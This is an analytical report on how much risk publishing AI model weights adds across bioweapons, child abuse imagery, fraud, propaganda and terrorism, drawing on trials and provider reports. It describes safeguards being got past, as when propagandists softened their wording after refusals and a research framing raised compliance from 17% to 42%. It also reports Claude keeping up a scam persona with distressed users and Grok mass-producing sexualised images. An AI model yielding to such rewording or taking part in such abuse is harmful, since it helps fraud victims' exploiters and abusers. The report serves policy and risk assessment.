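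Publishing weights adds much more risk if the alternative is access for vetted customers only. While only Z.ai's security partners had GLM-5.3, anyone who wanted to misuse it would have had to deceive one of them or steal it from them. Once the weights were published, anyone with suitable hardware could use nearly the same exploit-building ability that Anthropic had reserved for its own partners. The attacks of 2026 mostly relied on old, preventable weaknesses, so they provide little evidence of how much damage that ability can do. As organisations fix those weaknesses, attackers will have more reason to use models to build exploits.

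## Biological weapons, sexual imagery, fraud and influence campaigns

Publishing a model's weights adds the most risk when an unrestricted model would help people do a lot of harm and a closed service would withhold that help. Both conditions already hold for sexual images of children, which offenders prefer to make with downloaded image models. The best closed services withhold a lot in biology, but it is less clear how much models help people with dangerous laboratory work. Models clearly help with fraud and propaganda, but closed services give much of the same help.

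A short formula captures this:

added risk = h × w

Here h is the extra harm people could do with an unrestricted model compared with having no model, and w is the share of that harm that closed access would prevent. If an unrestricted model would enable 100 extra crimes a year and closed access would prevent 90 of them, publishing the weights adds 90 crimes a year. If closed access would prevent only ten, publishing adds ten, even though the model is just as useful to criminals.

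### Biological weapons

Developers put stronger safeguards on biology than on almost any other area, so w can be high. UK AISI's experts needed more than seven hours to get past one leading model's biology safeguards.

Companies have also started to say that h may no longer be close to zero. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology requests models refuse, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for helping experts or for helping to develop new weapons. If someone published a model with this ability, anyone who removed its refusals would get help that Anthropic tries to block.

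Anthropic's biology classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and they let through much research that could serve good or bad purposes. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the goal was to weaken a virus, though the results could also help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers redesigned toxins with little interference. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm.

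Publishing weights therefore removes little protection against experts doing ambiguous research, apart from monitoring. The bird flu researcher is a partial exception, because the classifiers limited him to weaker models. Anthropic estimates that he got mostly clerical help, and much less help than its stronger models could have given.

Experts can already download many specialised tools, such as models trained on genetic sequences or proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assessed 57 leading biological AI tools and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Publishing the weights of another general chatbot does not change what these tools can do, but it might help less skilled people use them.

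### What models add in the laboratory

Models make novices much better at biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

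The models included closed ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both good and dangerous uses. Safeguards on the closed models therefore kept little of this information from them in 2025. Developers may not have meant to block many of these questions, since students and vaccine researchers ask similar ones.

Laboratory work is harder to help with. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading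 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The models made no clear difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Pooling the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

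The trial is useful for judging openness because the researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so participants used something close to a published copy, though with its refusal training intact. With the internet alone, 6.6% of participants completed the three core tasks. The top of the plausible range for success with AI was 2.35 times that rate, or about 15.5%. Publishing the weights of a similar model in 2025 could therefore have raised a novice's chance of completing this work by roughly nine percentage points at most, even if closed safeguards would have withheld all of the model's help.

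That limit no longer holds if newer models give better advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked again at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The chat transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

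Among those who used a workable approach, 41% succeeded, rather than the 21% implied by the original figures. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose a workable approach may also have been better at the bench work. But Rodriguez and colleagues, in a joint analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

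Scientists at SecureBio also doubt that inexperience in the laboratory protects people for long. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the debate has treated both as one large barrier. The trial only partly supports them, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still did not succeed within the eight weeks. It also left out most of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining a dangerous pathogen, producing enough of it and spreading it.

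Evidence about laboratory work will probably keep lagging behind the models. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group where one of the trial's senior authors works, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Computer-based tests are faster, and they suggest that models are becoming more capable. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk. But computer-based tests can give very different results from laboratory trials. In the 2025 studies, AI quadrupled novices' accuracy at a computer and barely changed how many finished the laboratory work.

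The added risk also depends heavily on how many people a successful attack would kill. To take invented numbers, suppose ten novices a year try to make a weapon, and an unrestricted model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. If closed access would prevent 90% of that increase, publishing the weights adds 0.036 attacks a year, or one every 28 years. That means about one extra death every three years if each attack kills ten people, but an average of 3,600 a year if each kills 100,000. People who agree about the laboratory evidence can therefore still disagree about publishing a model because they expect different death tolls.

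### Sexual images of children

Downloadable image models "remain the tool of choice" for people who use AI to make sexual images of children, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s *Harm without limits* (2026). The IWF is a British organisation that finds such images online and works to remove them. Its analysts read the forums where offenders discuss their tools, so it has unusually direct evidence about why offenders choose these models.

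One reason is that offenders can train the models further. They make and trade small add-on files that cause a general image model to produce a particular person or act. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 customised models on one dark-web forum. Some produced likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors or child sports stars. A provider that screened its customers' training images could refuse to make such a model, but nobody screens what people do with downloaded weights.

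Privacy is the other main reason. IWF analysts have seen offenders warn one another not to use online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records and trace users. Some forums ban members who try to use them. These offenders state their fear of being traced openly, whereas Saxe could only infer it among hackers. But these communities care a lot about anonymity, and less careful offenders may behave differently.

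The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, published by the IWF, notes that many more open video models became available that year, but also that the totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The increase is good evidence that the problem has grown, but it does not show how much of the growth came from published weights. The IWF also cannot see images that people keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted networks, so the real total is probably much higher.

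People can make abusive images with an app that someone else runs, without having the model's weights themselves. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, and investigators identified 11 boys who had helped to make or spread the pictures. A person with a downloaded model can offer such an app to thousands of users who could not set up the model themselves.

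For customised models of real children, w is probably close to one when the closed provider takes the problem seriously. Because the harm is also already happening, this is the strongest case that publishing weights has added a large risk. Runway's attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little anyone can do about models already in circulation.

### Grok and the provider's choice

Closed access protects people only if the model's owner chooses to restrict its use. On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X became able to ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

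The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. The centre sampled 20,000 images and used AI to help sort them. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. SpaceDaily reports that the estimated total included 23,000 images that appeared to show children, and that several countries banned Grok.

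The total is fairly reliable if the sorting was accurate, because 20,000 is a large sample. The figure for children is less certain, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 18,000 to 28,000. The figure for children also isn't comparable with the IWF's 8,029, which covers only material that analysts assessed as showing realistic child sexual abuse.

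People could make these images without Grok's weights. While the feature was unrestricted, w was close to zero for requests to undress adults, so publishing the model would have removed almost no protection against such requests. It would still have let people train the model on images of particular victims and work in private.

The owner later limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav. A developer that had published the weights could not have imposed either restriction. If people had kept making images at the rate of the first 11 days, they would have made about 100 million in a year, though interest would probably have faded. Outsiders could count Grok's images only because Grok posted them on X. There is no similar count for models that people run at home, so Grok's larger known total is not evidence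 that closed image models do more harm than open ones.

### Fraud

Scammers have used closed models on a large scale without much trouble. One Chinese studio that ran thousands of fake profiles on dating apps sent roughly 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, with up to 94 per person. It had more than 20 apps and charged users to keep chatting.

The studio used Claude to hold the conversations, another company's smaller model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. The workers handled video calls, which made the apps look genuine. Anthropic found that Claude's reasoning sometimes noted that a user seemed ill or distressed, but Claude still answered as the fake person. Banning the studio from one company's models removes only one part of such a business.

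Other criminals use services that choose the model for them. In 2025, for example, someone offered scammers a Telegram bot that wrote their dating messages. The operator of such a bot can switch between closed and open models without telling customers, who only need to know whether its messages work.

Fraud is hard for a safeguard to catch because a dishonest message can be identical to an honest one, and harder still because few users are fraudsters. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive message comes from a fraudster, and a filter flags 90% of fraudulent requests and 2% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 fraudulent ones and 19,980 honest ones, about 22 honest requests for every fraudulent one.

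The same filter's blocks are correct much more often when a larger share of requests is malicious. Suppose one in ten of the most dangerous biology questions comes from someone who means harm. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter stops 90 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly blocks 18 of the 900 innocent ones, so five out of six blocks are correct. A developer can accept that error rate. If it blocked 22 honest customers for every fraudster, it would lose its customers to a competitor or to an open model.

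Publishing weights therefore removes little protection against a single fraudulent message. It matters more for bulk campaigns, which make so little profit per message that they could become unprofitable if a provider kept banning their accounts. Checks outside the AI service can also fail. The dating studio, for example, had built its apps to hide their payment systems from app-store reviewers.

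### Influence campaigns

Propagandists also get most of what they want from closed models. The nine influence operations that Anthropic reported included four people who used Claude to edit or write material for Russian state media, and three accounts that worked for or on behalf of Iranian propaganda institutions. Another was a Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used voter records to tailor its campaign to each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

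Most of these operations reached few real people. Anthropic rated them on a six-point scale, where one means that content stayed within a single community and six is the widest impact. The Malaysian operation scored two. A Russian one in the Central African Republic scored four because it had a daily outlet on a local radio station. In the Russian state-media work, one post that investigators matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. AI makes the text easier to write, but finding an audience remains difficult, so h seems to be small for most campaigns.

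Safeguards on the closed model stopped some requests. The propagandist wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so he used claims from anonymous sources instead. A model without refusals might have written the accusations, so publishing weights could add more risk for the few requests that endanger particular people than for the rest of a campaign. In Malaysia, the company softened its wording after refusals until Claude helped.

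Monitoring probably does more against influence campaigns than refusals do, because a provider can sometimes ban an operation before it has built an audience. But this evidence comes only from operations that used Claude, so it excludes campaigns that ran an open model privately. Social networks can still find the fake accounts, which look the same whichever model wrote the posts.

### Terrorism

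Models' answers to terrorist requests vary more between developers than between open and closed access. In the pilot test published in July 2026, researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open models and four closed ones. Claude and an open model, Falcon3, ranked safest, with MiniMax, another open developer, close behind. Four closed models are too few to support much of a conclusion about closed models as a group.

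About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would find. The researchers asked each question only once and used no jailbreaks, so a persistent user would probably get more. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about topics such as planning and avoiding detection. Much of the advice on these topics resembles what a journalist or an event organiser might want, and it is hard to block for the same reason that help with fraud is.

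Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, while leaving the technical content alone, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Someone who lies about his purpose can therefore get a good deal of help without the weights. Publishing the weights lets him get help with nearly any request, because altered copies comply with nearly everything. It also gives him privacy, which may matter a great deal to a person planning an attack alone, who risks arrest if a provider reports him.

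The same researchers have recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures do not show how many people would have died without AI, or how many of the attackers used open models.

### The harms compared

This table compares publishing a model with offering it through a public service whose owner seriously tries to prevent misuse. The sizes are rough judgements.

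| Harm | Power that matters most | Closed safeguards | Likely added risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | working without monitoring or bans | weak refusals, better monitoring | moderate | many cases, but few show who ran the model |
| Biological weapons | removing refusals | strong against novices, weaker for ambiguous expert research | small for models of 2025, possibly very large for later ones | one large laboratory trial, on old models |
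| Sexual images of children | custom training and privacy | strong | large, and already happening | good on offenders' choice of tools, poor on totals |
| Sexual images of adults | custom training | strong if the owner chooses, nearly absent on Grok at first | large compared with a careful service, small compared with Grok in early January 2026 | good for Grok, poor for open models |
| Fraud | high volume without bans | weak | small for most fraud, moderate for bulk campaigns | poor, mostly cases that providers chose to report |
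| Influence campaigns | high volume and privacy | weak refusals, some early bans | small | nine detailed cases, all involving Claude |
| Terrorist planning | removing refusals and privacy | uneven | small to moderate | one pilot test of single questions |
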